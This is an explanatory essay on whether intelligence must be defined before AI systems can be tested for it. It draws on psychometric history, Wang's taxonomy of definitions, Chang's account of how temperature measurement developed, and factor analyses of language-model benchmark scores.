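# Must intelligence be defined before AI can be tested for it?

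## What is being tested, and how long its definition has been disputed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things people do with their minds, such as reasoning, learning and using language. Researchers usually judge such a system by scoring it on a set of tasks. The scores measure how well it did those tasks, but many people also want to know whether the system is intelligent. That is harder to settle, because researchers have argued for more than a century about what intelligence is, first in people and then in machines. A common response is that researchers must define intelligence before they can test for it. Whether that is right depends on what sort of property intelligence is and what a definition of it would have to do.

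### Constructs and definitions

Nobody observes intelligence directly. A teacher watches a pupil solve an unfamiliar equation and infers an ability that should show up in other problems too. Psychologists call a property that people can only infer from behaviour a construct. Memory and anxiety are also constructs. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) point out in *Defining intelligence* that the natural sciences have constructs too, such as energy in physics, the chemical bond in chemistry and fitness in biology.

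Temperature is a good first example because little about it is now in doubt. A person reading a thermometer sees the height of a column of liquid and infers the temperature from it, assuming that the liquid expands regularly as it warms. Heat also lengthens a metal bar and makes a gas press harder on its container. These effects agree with one another, so it is reasonable to think that one property explains them all. Physicists can also say what that property is, in terms of the motion of molecules.

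The first step of the same inference works for intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which hints at something shared, but no theory as well established as molecular physics explains what the shared thing is. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used temperature to illustrate explication, the replacement of a vague everyday idea with an exact one that connects with the rest of a science. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) applies this method to intelligence and accepts its consequence that an explication can be more or less satisfactory for scientific work, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is *correct*, since the everyday idea was never exact enough to settle the matter.

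People who ask for "a definition" may want different things. A dictionary definition reports how people use a word. The American Heritage Dictionary, for instance, defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge". That is enough for someone reading a newspaper, but it gives a tester very little guidance. Chen makes the same criticism of the Cambridge Dictionary's entry, which relies on the words "understand" and "learn well". Scientists have no settled definition of understanding either, and learning well may mean different things for a child and a computer.

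A working definition is one that a researcher adopts to set a goal or a test. It can differ from ordinary usage as long as it is useful. The AI researcher Pei Wang likewise says that a definition of AI gives the study of AI an objective. Two laboratories with different working definitions may therefore build different machines and each consider its own result progress.

An operational definition of a property specifies the procedure that decides whether, or how much, something has it. A notorious example is the psychologist Edwin Boring's statement that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, call this "empty and circular", and they are right if it is taken as an account of what intelligence is. But Boring used it more modestly, to caution against reading too much into test scores. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923),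 he objected to testers' claims that the average adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen and that mental growth stopped there. He replied that this could be true only of intelligence "as the tests test it", and that the tests left out a vast number of special abilities.

Gignac and Szodorai offer a more careful operational definition for machines. They would judge an artificial system by the best its algorithms can do on a "novel standardized task with veridical scoring". "Novel" means that the system has not encountered the task before. "Standardized" means that everyone tested gets the same instructions and procedure, and "veridical" means that the answers are right or wrong by widely agreed criteria. Most of the difficulty lies in establishing novelty. A person can usually say whether a puzzle is new to them, but even the makers of a system trained on a large part of the internet may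 struggle to find out whether a task is new to it.

### Benchmarks, skill and "AGI"

AI researchers usually test and compare systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark most directly measures skill, meaning how well a system performs a particular task now. Skill is different from readiness to learn new tasks, and a system may be highly skilled because its developers trained it on very similar problems. Gignac and Szodorai therefore insist on novelty. They concluded from the systems of early 2024 that the evidence favoured "artificial achievement and expertise" over artificial intelligence.

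Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the construct the test is said to measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two threats to it. Problems meant to test reasoning may also depend on some other ability, so failure is weak evidence about reasoning. The paper recommends tasks that isolate one ability at a time. The system may also have seen the problems during training, in which case success is weak evidence about reasoning. The paper recommends private test questions to address this.

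The "AGI" in the title of Burnell and colleagues' paper stands for artificial general intelligence, which loosely means AI with broad, roughly human-level ability. Its exact meaning is disputed, and even the early descriptions differed. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could take over essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001 Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the same phrase for a book by Ben Goertzel, which was published under that title in 2007. The book's description of AGI includes some self-understanding, "autonomous self-control", and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was created. A machine could fit one description and not the other, because Gubrud's doesn't include self-understanding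 and the book's doesn't compare the system's speed with a brain's.

Later definitions have only added more choices. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, sorted the definitions of AGI into a taxonomy and found "incompatible values and assumptions" among them. In the 2026 DeepMind paper, a quarter of a century after Legg coined the term, he and his co-authors still complain of a lack of clarity about how to measure AGI.

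### A century of definitions

Psychologists argued over how to define intelligence long before computer scientists did. The first useful intelligence test, the Binet-Simon scale, appeared in France in 1905. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, remark that it came somewhat prematurely, before scientists had paid much attention to the concept of intelligence. In 1921, when American schools could already buy intelligence tests, the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of fourteen leading investigators on what intelligence was and how to measure it.

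Their answers overlapped but differed. In the symposium, *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Edward Thorndike defined intellect as "the power of good responses", judged by the standard of truth or fact. Colvin preferred the capacity to learn, partly because this definition counted animals' trial-and-error learning as intelligence. Rudolf Pintner wrote of adapting to relatively new situations, and Lewis Terman equated intelligence with abstract thinking. A rat that learns a maze has some intelligence by Colvin's definition but probably none by Terman's.

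Several of the contributors worried about what is now called construct validity. Thorndike held that the value of a score lay in what it predicted about a person's other intellectual work. He expected a twelve-year-old boy's results on a set of standard tests to predict his "book-learning" rather accurately, his thinking about machines, crops or merchandise less accurately, and his thinking about other people perhaps less accurately still. Thorndike thought that assuming the tests had captured one general power behind all of these would go against everything known about the intellect.

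Two years before Boring's article, Terman (1921), whose Stanford-Binet scale was one of those tests, warned in *Intelligence and Its Measurement* against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass a given scale. He also warned against the opposite mistake of judging a test by any convenient outside standard, such as success as a streetcar driver.

Colvin's worry is the most relevant to machines. Many of the tests measured vocabulary, general information or arithmetic. Colvin accepted these as measures of the ability to learn, but only on the assumption that everyone tested had had the same opportunity to learn the material. If two children have had the same schooling and one knows more words, that child probably learns faster. A language model has been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, so comparing its vocabulary with a child's gives almost no evidence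 of which learns faster.

Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with two dozen experts and, according to Gignac and Szodorai, got two dozen different definitions. Urbina and Dillon think the experts' views may have diverged further between the two surveys as psychology expanded. Sternberg and Kaufman instead stress that learning and adaptation were prominent in both, and that the main addition in 1986 was metacognition, the ability to understand and control one's own thinking. Both can be true, since experts can agree on the main components of intelligence and still disagree about how they fit together. In the 1990s, 52 professors signed a common statement that described intelligence as the ability to reason, plan, solve problems and think abstractly, among other things. Gignac and Szodorai object that this is a list of examples that doesn't explain what makes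 them examples of one property.

These were mostly Western psychologists, and definitions vary much more outside that group. Sternberg and Kaufman report that *ngware*, the word for intelligence in Zimbabwe, means being prudent and cautious, especially with other people, and that Chewa adults in Zambia considered cooperativeness and obedience part of intelligence. They also describe a study in San Jose, California, where parents from different ethnic groups had different ideas of intelligence. The closer a group's idea was to that of the schoolteachers, the better its children did at school. The choice of definition can decide who is judged intelligent, even without a formal test.

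AI researchers inherited this dispute and added definitions of their own. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70 definitions, including 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", while Roger Schank defined it as "getting better over time". A chess program that beats every human player but never improves would meet Minsky's definition but not Schank's.

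Legg and Hutter nevertheless wrote that many of the definitions amount to the same thing once "suitably interpreted", and they condensed the common features into one line, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definitions do need some interpretation to fit it. The word "goal" occurs in nine of the 18 definitions by AI researchers but in only two of the 35 by psychologists. The line also leaves out learning, which for Colvin was the whole of intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that learning is implicit, because an agent that could not learn would not succeed in many environments. That is a substantive claim about how agents succeed, and someone who defines intelligence as learning need not accept the line as a paraphrase of that definition.

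In *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis reported on a survey meant to help create a unified message about the goal and definition of AI for researchers, policymakers and the public. They wrote that intelligence "remains ill-defined" and that theories of it had confused both researchers and the public. Lewis's invitation asked recipients to forward it to "any homo sapiens" who might be interested. The answers are therefore an unreliable guide to expert opinion, because the respondents were volunteers and not a random sample of any profession.

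*Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"* (2020), edited by Monett, Lewis and Kristinn Thórisson, was another attempt at a definition. It appeared in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in March 2020 and was devoted to Wang's argument that the field needs a good definition and that intelligence is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. More than a dozen researchers, including Legg, contributed commentaries and Wang replied, but they reached no consensus.

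The commentators raised different objections. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang had defined intelligence but left AI undefined. Crosby and Shevlin, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accepted much of Wang's proposal but wanted success at tasks to count for somewhat more. The computer scientist Peter Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, rejected the idea of converging on one definition. He argued for a "big tent" in which many working definitions coexist, and saw no reason to call research misguided just because it was not tied to any of them.

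Some evidence suggests that researchers disagree less about intelligence than the number of definitions implies. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) gave 303 researchers a list of ten criteria and asked which ones mattered to their own use of the word. About 86% chose generalization (handling new kinds of data and situations), and about 83% chose each of adaptability and reasoning. The choices did not differ significantly between research fields. But ticking "reasoning" is much easier than saying how much of it a system needs, or whether it can make up for weak planning. Another 86 people began the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them stopped when they had given their personal details and reached the questions about intelligence. Højer and colleagues suspect that even researchers interested enough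 to volunteer found it hard to specify what they meant.

Chen wrote in January 2026 that none of the proposed definitions is widely agreed upon. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence!*, Samuel (2026) was gathering definitions of AI from more than a hundred co-authors because common ones were still lacking.

Researchers draw three lessons from this history. Some, including Wang, hold that a field must choose a working definition before its tests can show anything about intelligence. Others would start measuring with a rough idea of intelligence and use the results to improve the definition. A third group would replace the question of whether a machine is intelligent with one that a test can answer.

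## The case that a definition must come first

Suppose a program scores 85% on a difficult physics exam. The score shows that it can answer those questions. To conclude anything about its intelligence, someone has to add a rule, perhaps that any system that answers difficult questions is intelligent, or that it is intelligent only if nobody trained it on similar ones. People who want a definition first think the rule has to come from there. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

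1. A test result bears on intelligence only through a rule that links results to intelligence.
2. That rule comes from a definition of intelligence.
3. Rival definitions give rival rules, which can disagree about the same results.
4. So until the tester chooses a definition, no result settles whether a system is intelligent, or which of two systems is more so.

Pei Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that for comparing or measuring a property "a precondition is to have a clear definition of the property", and that intelligence lacks one. He didn't think a definition would be enough, because any choice of test problems brings in some bias. In his view, each test adds evidence but none settles the matter for good.

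François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that AI needs a definition of intelligence because clear goals and benchmarks drive scientific progress. AI researchers had defined their goals precisely only for narrow tasks, and he suggested that this was perhaps why they had succeeded only at those. He wanted an "actionable" definition, precise enough to serve as a target and to measure progress towards it. Dictionary definitions are too loose for that. He also rejected the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, because it leaves the decision to judges who have no clear definition either.

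Chollet's suggestion about progress now looks weak, because developers have since built language models that handle a very wide range of subjects without agreeing on what intelligence is. But his argument about testing still holds. He argued that researchers who don't state a definition use an unstated one, which may be bad. In his example, nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong human player must have learned, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. Chess skill is therefore decent evidence of intelligence in a person. A chess program, however, may owe its skill to its programmers, in which case its wins are mostly evidence of their intelligence. Researchers who treated wins at board games as steps towards general intelligence were wrongly applying to machines a rule that works for people.

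Some disputes also can't be resolved without a stated definition. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who complained that whenever a program did something new, such as playing good checkers, critics answered "that's not thinking". The critics may have been changing their standard to keep machines out, or the program may have shown them that checkers takes less thought than they had supposed. Nobody can tell which without knowing what the critics meant by "thinking" before they saw the program play.

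So the first premise seems true. The second is more doubtful, because a rule might come from somewhere other than a definition. People had useful thermometers before physicists could say what temperature was. The conclusion should also be limited to cases where definitions disagree about the system being tested. A program that prints the number 7 whatever anyone types is not intelligent by any serious definition, and nobody has to choose one to say so.

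### Five ways to resemble a person

Wang's 2019 paper *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, which the special issue debated, gives a simple scheme for seeing how far definitions of intelligence can disagree. Wang describes both humans and computers by their percepts (what comes in), internal states and actions (what goes out). When a student sits an exam, the question is a percept, the changes in her brain as she works on it are internal states, and the answer she writes is an action. Wang calls the full sequences of these P, S and A. A working definition of intelligence specifies the respect in which a computer, C, has to resemble a human, H. Wang sorts the existing definitions into five families. In the table, ≈ means "is similar to", and small letters stand for single percepts and actions.

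| Family | What has to be similar | In symbols | Test it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Percepts, internal states and actions | P(C) ≈ P(H), S(C) ≈ S(H), A(C) ≈ A(H) | Compare the system with a human brain |
| Behaviour | Percepts and actions | P(C) ≈ P(H), A(C) ≈ A(H) | The Turing test |
| Capability | The solutions to particular problems | p(C) ≈ p(H) and a(C) ≈ a(H), at some moment for each | Hard problems and benchmarks |
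| Function | The way each problem leads to a solution | f(C) ≈ f(H), where f turns one percept into one action | A checklist of functions such as reasoning and planning |
| Principle | The way a whole history of experience leads to behaviour | F(C) ≈ F(H), where F turns all of P into all of A | How well the system follows a general principle, such as rationality |

The last two rows look alike, but only one can describe a student who learns. Suppose she gets a question wrong in May, learns from the mistake and gets the same question right in June. A fixed function from questions to answers can't describe her, because she gave two answers to the same question, but a function from her whole history to her behaviour can, because by June her history includes the mistake.

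Wang finds a fault in each family. Definitions by structure are too closely tied to humans, just as defining flying as flying like a bird would exclude many good aircraft. Definitions by behaviour have a similar fault, because an intelligent alien would probably fail the Turing test. (Turing offered the test as a sufficient condition for thinking and allowed that a machine might think in a very different way.) Definitions by capability require someone to decide which problems need intelligence. If those are the problems only humans can solve, each one drops off the list as soon as a machine solves it. Researchers who define intelligence by its functions tend to study each function separately, under assumptions that conflict when they try to combine the results. Definitions by principle need a neat explanation of intelligence, and many researchers doubt that anything so varied has one. Wang's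 own definition, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, belongs to this last family.

The five families of definition are all views of the human mind, and a person fits all of them at once. Wang compares them to views of a mountain in a poem by Su Shi, which looks like a range from one side and a cliff from another. A machine might fit only some of the definitions. Even an accurate simulation of a human brain might not behave like a person, for instance, because human behaviour also depends on a human body and a human life. People who test machines therefore have to consider differences between the families that testers of people could largely ignore.

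The differences are easy to miss because the tests look similar. In the 2022 paper, Wang observes that systems are judged by giving them tasks in every family except probably structure. Two laboratories could therefore run the same test, agree on every score and still disagree about which system is more intelligent.

### Performance against improvement

Wang shows how with two quantities. S(t) is a system's problem-solving score at time t (S does not refer to internal states here), and S′(t) is the rate at which that score changes. Static testing, the usual kind, uses S(t), while dynamic testing uses S′(t).

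Suppose Program A always scores 90 on a test because nothing in it changes, while Program B's score rises from 20 to 60 in ten days. On day ten, A is more intelligent by Minsky's definition, the ability to solve hard problems, and B is more intelligent by Schank's, getting better over time. Running the test again more carefully would not settle which is more intelligent, since nobody disputes the scores.

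Waiting might not help. If B kept improving at the same pace, it would pass A after seventeen and a half days and then be ahead on both counts, but it might instead level off at 70. Wang describes ordinary machine learning in much this way, with the score climbing during training, the rate of improvement falling towards zero, and the finished system staying roughly as it is.

Wang thinks the rate is closer to what people mean by intelligence, and the score is better called skill or expertise. Like Colvin, he accepts that scores can show how fast people learn, but his reason is that people start life with fairly similar abilities. The original intelligence quotient, which divided a child's "mental age" by their actual age, had the idea of a rate built in. Computers have no common starting point. A program that scores 90 today may have learned everything in the past week, or a programmer may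 have put in all the answers before it first ran, and no one can tell which from the score alone.

That is a good reason not to read a machine's score the way we read a child's, but S′(t) may not be the right replacement. Going from 20 to 60 may be much easier than going from 90 to 94, and a program at 90 has only ten points left to gain on a test marked out of 100. B's rate also depends on the amount and quality of its practice in those ten days. Anyone who defines intelligence as improvement has to settle these matters before a tester can use the definition.

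### Stated, shared and correct definitions

The claim that a definition must come first can mean that testers must state the definition they use, that the whole field must share a definition, or that someone must find the one correct definition. The argument supports only the requirement that testers state their definition.

The two programs show why. If a tester defines "intelligence" as rate of improvement, anyone can check that B ranks higher by that definition. A reader who cares about performance can use the same figures to rank A higher. Neither needs the other's agreement. The tester only has to state the definition when reporting that B is "more intelligent".

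Some people want a shared definition. Abramowicz, of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, concludes that scholars should create and agree on a universal terminology for AI so that they and the public can follow the debate. Gignac and Szodorai expect inconsistent concepts to slow a field down if they fragment its research. Wang adds that people who mean different things by "AI" are unlikely to agree on benchmarks or milestones. These may be good reasons, but they concern how well researchers work together, which is not part of the numbered argument.

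A shared definition is harder to avoid when two groups want to place their systems on one scale. Wang calls common measurements meaningless for systems built on very different understandings of intelligence. Dumouchel (2019), in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, agrees that we cannot measure human and artificial intelligence on a single scale while intelligence remains ill-defined, but he thinks we can still compare the two and may understand both better as a result. Similarly, someone can report that one system performs better and another improves faster without combining those facts into a single score.

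Stone wants many working definitions to coexist, but he agrees with Wang that it is useful to specify one's own. He thinks the field will need different definitions as its knowledge and tools improve. He also rejects the claim that policymakers need a single definition. He argues that AI is not one thing, so they should make policy for the particular technologies used in each sector. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likewise recommends specific goals and a plurality of goals and approaches. Researchers following that advice would say exactly what their project was trying to achieve, while other projects could have different goals.

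Wang himself rejects the demand for a uniquely correct definition. In the 2019 paper he writes that "there is no correct working definition of AI", because each existing definition has some theoretical or practical value.

He also concedes there that a clear definition, though highly desirable, is "not a precondition for a concept to be used in scientific research". Physics, chemistry and biology acquired their boundaries gradually, without starting from a definition of the field. This concession is compatible with his 2022 statement, despite seeming to contradict it, if the 2022 statement applies only to comparing and measuring, since researchers can discuss and investigate something long before they can measure it.

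Wang also holds that all AI researchers, even those who think discussing definitions is a waste of time, have a working definition, if only one implicit in their goals and choice of tests. But if choosing a test counts as adopting a definition, nobody could test AI before defining intelligence. The demand that a definition come first therefore has content only if it means that researchers should make their definitions explicit, which is what Chollet's chess example supports.

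### Choosing a working definition

If no working definition is correct, a researcher needs other grounds for preferring one. Wang takes four from Carnap, who set them out in 1950 before defining probability:

- **Similarity.** The definition should stay close to the core of ordinary usage. For Wang it has to count a normal human as intelligent, leave room for animals and aliens, and exclude an ordinary sorting program.
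- **Exactness.** It should draw a line or, if intelligence comes in degrees, give guidance on determining the degree. Defining intelligence by "mind" or "thinking" only moves the problem to another vague word.
- **Fruitfulness.** It should guide research, for instance by indicating which features of human intelligence a machine has to reproduce and which its builders can ignore.
- **Simplicity.** Wang's reason for this one is economy, since a simpler concept is easier to use.

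A definition can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned their line about achieving goals in many environments into a mathematical measure. Wang admires the measure's exactness and simplicity but questions whether it is fruitful or close to ordinary usage. The theoretical agent behind it has unlimited computing power and in effect examines every possibility before picking the best, which most people would not call an intelligent way to solve a problem. Stone finds Wang's own definition inexact because it takes two and a half pages to explain what "insufficient knowledge and resources" means.

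Rapaport doubts that a short, exact definition is possible. Intelligence may be what philosophers call a family-resemblance concept, like "game". Chess resembles football in some ways and patience in others, but there may be no feature that all games share and nothing else has. Rapaport would replace "intelligence" with "cognition" and explain cognition with a rough list that includes belief, language, memory, perception and planning. He expects each item to become precise to the extent that AI research succeeds. The research would then produce the exactness that Chollet wanted at the start.

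Wang accepts that researchers weigh the four criteria differently and that the weights are subjective. Two careful people could therefore apply all four and choose different definitions, although both would probably reject a dictionary's. The similarity criterion is also awkward for the view that a definition must come first, because to check that a definition includes people and excludes sorting programs, a researcher must already know that people are intelligent and sorting programs are not.

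### Clear cases

Plato's Socrates asks people what holiness or courage is and is rarely content with examples. In a 1966 paper on Plato's *Euthyphro*, the philosopher Peter Geach accused him of a fallacy. According to Wolfsdorf's *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, Geach's charge was that Socrates believed nobody can know a word applies to something without being able to give a general criterion for it, and that examples are no use in finding out what the word means. Geach wrote that "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms", and that a set of examples may be more useful than a formal definition.

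The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen used the same idea in a 2026 commentary in *Nature*. They wrote that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it even though it calculates better than humans do. The four accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary and that no single test is decisive, but they think the evidence has accumulated and that, by reasonable standards, some current AI systems are generally intelligent.

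People can recognise clear cases of intelligence without defining it, but a language model is not a clear case. Many rules correctly classify people as intelligent and calculators as not intelligent. A rule based on the range of questions a system can answer groups language models with people, while one based on how the system arrives at its answers may group them with calculators.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin defended the second kind of rule in the comments on Daily Nous. He imagined a look-up table that stored a suitable reply for every possible input. It would give all the right answers but have no intelligence. He argued that we infer intelligence from a person's answers partly because we know that a human brain produced them. The example shows that two people can agree that humans are intelligent and calculators are not, but disagree about why. It doesn't show that language models work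 like look-up tables, and Maudlin granted that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, pointed out that the four had begun with a definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They later dismissed the demand for a body as "anthropocentric bias", although their definition uses humans as its standard and some human tasks involve moving about. Whether a language model qualifies may depend on whether those tasks count, and the clear cases don't settle that.

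Geach himself wrote that people who broadly agree on examples can look for a criterion that fits them, and people who agree on a criterion can apply it to examples. If they agree on neither, he called the discussion "abortive", because they don't know whether they mean the same thing by the word. In AI, people agree about whether a calculator or a human is intelligent, but much less about the systems they want to test. Legg and Hutter remarked that the lack of a definition is most acute for artificial systems that differ greatly from humans. Human examples also give the least guidance for those systems.

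Some readers of Plato similarly defend Socrates by arguing that he needs a definition only for borderline or controversial cases, such as whether the killing for which Euthyphro is prosecuting his father was unholy. Wolfsdorf believes Plato meant Socrates to hold a stronger position, but the weaker one is more plausible, whether or not Socrates held it. William Prior, in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, adds that even on Plato's strict view of knowledge, examples can help people find a definition, though people cannot be certain that an example is genuine until they have the definition.

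An AI researcher could likewise assume for now that people are intelligent and calculators are not, look for a definition that fits, and revise the definition or the examples if they conflict. The researcher would need a definition before judging a disputed system, but not before starting work.

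## The case that measurement can come before definition

Unlike those who want to define intelligence first, people who would rather measure first don't think the rule linking test results to intelligence has to come from a definition. They think a rough idea of intelligence is enough to pick some tests. Researchers can then compare the results, drop the tests that don't fit, and find out whether a single property explains the remaining results. They develop a proper definition later, from what they have measured. Scientists defined temperature this way, so the approach is at least possible.

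### Thermometers before a theory of heat

Galileo measured temperature in 1592 with a tube in which cooling air shrank and drew up water. About a century later Daniel Fahrenheit invented the mercury thermometer. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* points out that neither instrument depended on a theory of moving molecules.

They did need fixed points, which were hard to establish. Even the best thermometers of the 1770s differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, according to *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo's summary of the philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Air pressure was one known cause, but air dissolved in the water also affected when it boiled. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C before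 it boiled, explosively. Scientists got a dependable fixed point only by specifying the pressure and the vessel, and by putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water.

The harder problem lay between the fixed points. Suppose someone marks 0 on a mercury thermometer at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point, divides the space between into equal degrees, and does the same with thermometers that contain alcohol and water. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of notes on Chang's book, gives these readings for the three side by side:

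| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these liquids can expand evenly with temperature. To find out which, someone would have to compare each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, which they could only get from a thermometer. Chang states the problem generally. We infer a quantity X that we can't observe from a quantity Y that we can, using a law X = f(Y). To check the law, we need values of X that don't depend on it, and we have none. The problem is the same if X is intelligence and Y is a test score.

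De Luc tried to get independent values by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should end up exactly halfway between the two temperatures. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, halfway was 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so mercury looked best. But his calculation relied on a different untested law, that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. The chemist John Dalton objected that nobody had established this.

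In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. If temperature is a real quantity, a body has only one temperature at a time, so their readings should at least match. Mercury thermometers disagreed. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer with a crystal-glass tube read 360.5°C and one with ordinary glass read 354°C. But two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other, so Regnault concluded that he would trust only air thermometers above 100°C.

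His test needed no theory of heat, but it did need a mercury thermometer to correct for the air in the connecting tubes, even though his own results counted against mercury. Relying on it was reasonable because the tubes held little air and mercury was fairly reliable at those temperatures. Chang calls the general method epistemic iteration, in which researchers start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then correct the first. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, could define temperature by the theory of heat engines only after generations of this work, and even then someone had to connect his definition to actual gas thermometers.

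Regnault never proved that air thermometers were correct. His method could also have failed to single out one type of thermometer, if two types had each been self-consistent but had disagreed with each other.

### A common factor in human test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little obvious in common. He proposed that the tests all drew on a single factor, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reviews the century of research that followed, then applies its methods to machines.

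Psychologists describe the pattern with correlations. Two tests have a correlation of 1 if their scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 if the scores show no tendency to rise or fall together. A general factor is a single number for each person that summarises their scores on all the tests. A common way to compute something like it is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people, called the first component.

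The arithmetic is simple when every pair of tests has the same correlation, r. Put the scores of each of the k tests on a scale where their variance, a measure of spread, is 1. The total variance is then k. The first component weights all the tests equally, and its variance is 1 + (k − 1)r, because each test contributes its own variance of 1 plus r for each of the other k − 1 tests. So the first component's share of the total is

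(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Five tests that all correlate at 0.875 give (1 + 4 × 0.875) / 5, which is 4.5 / 5, or 90%.

The first component's share of the variance depends on the number of tests and how closely they are related. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the share is 75% for two tests, 60% for five and 54% for twelve. Even five completely unrelated tests give 20%. A high percentage from a short list of tests is therefore less impressive than it looks. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60%.

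There is better evidence for *g* than that percentage, and it resembles Regnault's evidence for air thermometers. Krakauer cites research in which independently built sets of tests, meant to measure different abilities, produced general factors that correlated above 0.95, so someone who ranks high by one set will almost certainly rank high by another. The factor also predicts how far people go in education and how well they do their jobs.

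None of this shows what *g* is. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a capacity in the mind that produces the pattern. The pattern could exist without the capacity. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern arises easily if each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, since any two samples will overlap. Others think abilities help one another develop, as when reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

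Boring's 1923 remark that intelligence is what the tests test belongs to this line of research. Chen quotes him as saying that there is no test of pure intelligence, and that nobody would have thought of intelligence as a separate thing if very different abilities had not seemed to share a "common factor". Boring also added a condition, that measurable intelligence is what the tests test "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". With that condition, the remark describes a provisional measure, something like the first crude thermometer.

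Han van der Maas and his co-authors defended the remark in a 2014 article that used it as the title, with the word "Seriously" added. They argued that the core of intelligence research is the fact that all the tests correlate. Chen accepts that the definition has been fruitful for research on people but thinks it is much too narrow. It doesn't cover animals, infants or anyone else who can't take the test. It also fits poorly with the Flynn effect, the steady rise in IQ scores of 5 to 25 points per generation. Taken literally, the remark implies that people became that much more intelligent, which many scholars don't believe.

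The literal reading works even less well for machines. Computer scientists have already built a system specifically to solve IQ-test problems, and by this definition it might be very intelligent even if it could do nothing else. The definition also leaves open which tests count. If each test defines its own intelligence, there are as many intelligences as tests, just as there would be separate mercury and alcohol temperatures if nobody had required the two kinds of thermometer to agree.

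### The same analysis on language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, treated language models as the people taking the tests. They began with 3,862 models from the Hugging Face website, removed near-copies until 591 remained, and compared their scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every correlation was positive. The average was 0.73, against 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests. Their general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. (By the formula above, a first component would have taken at least 75%. They used a different statistical model, which assigned some of what the tests shared to a narrower factor for reading and knowledge.)

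They had expected to find four narrower abilities under the general one, similar to those psychologists find in people, but their model of that structure failed. They named the general factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it was intelligence or only achievement, the result of training on similar material. Krakauer says they settled on achievement, which is a stronger claim than they made.

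Krakauer's own study covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the scores are missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of the benchmarks he used as a core set, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component took 90% of the variance. He then left out the science test and analysed the models period by period:

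| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer reads this as a rise and fall in the correlation between models' abilities. While every laboratory was training bigger models on more text, a better model was better at everything. Then laboratories began to specialise, and some built models that reason at length before answering, so a model that was better at one task became less likely to be better at the others.

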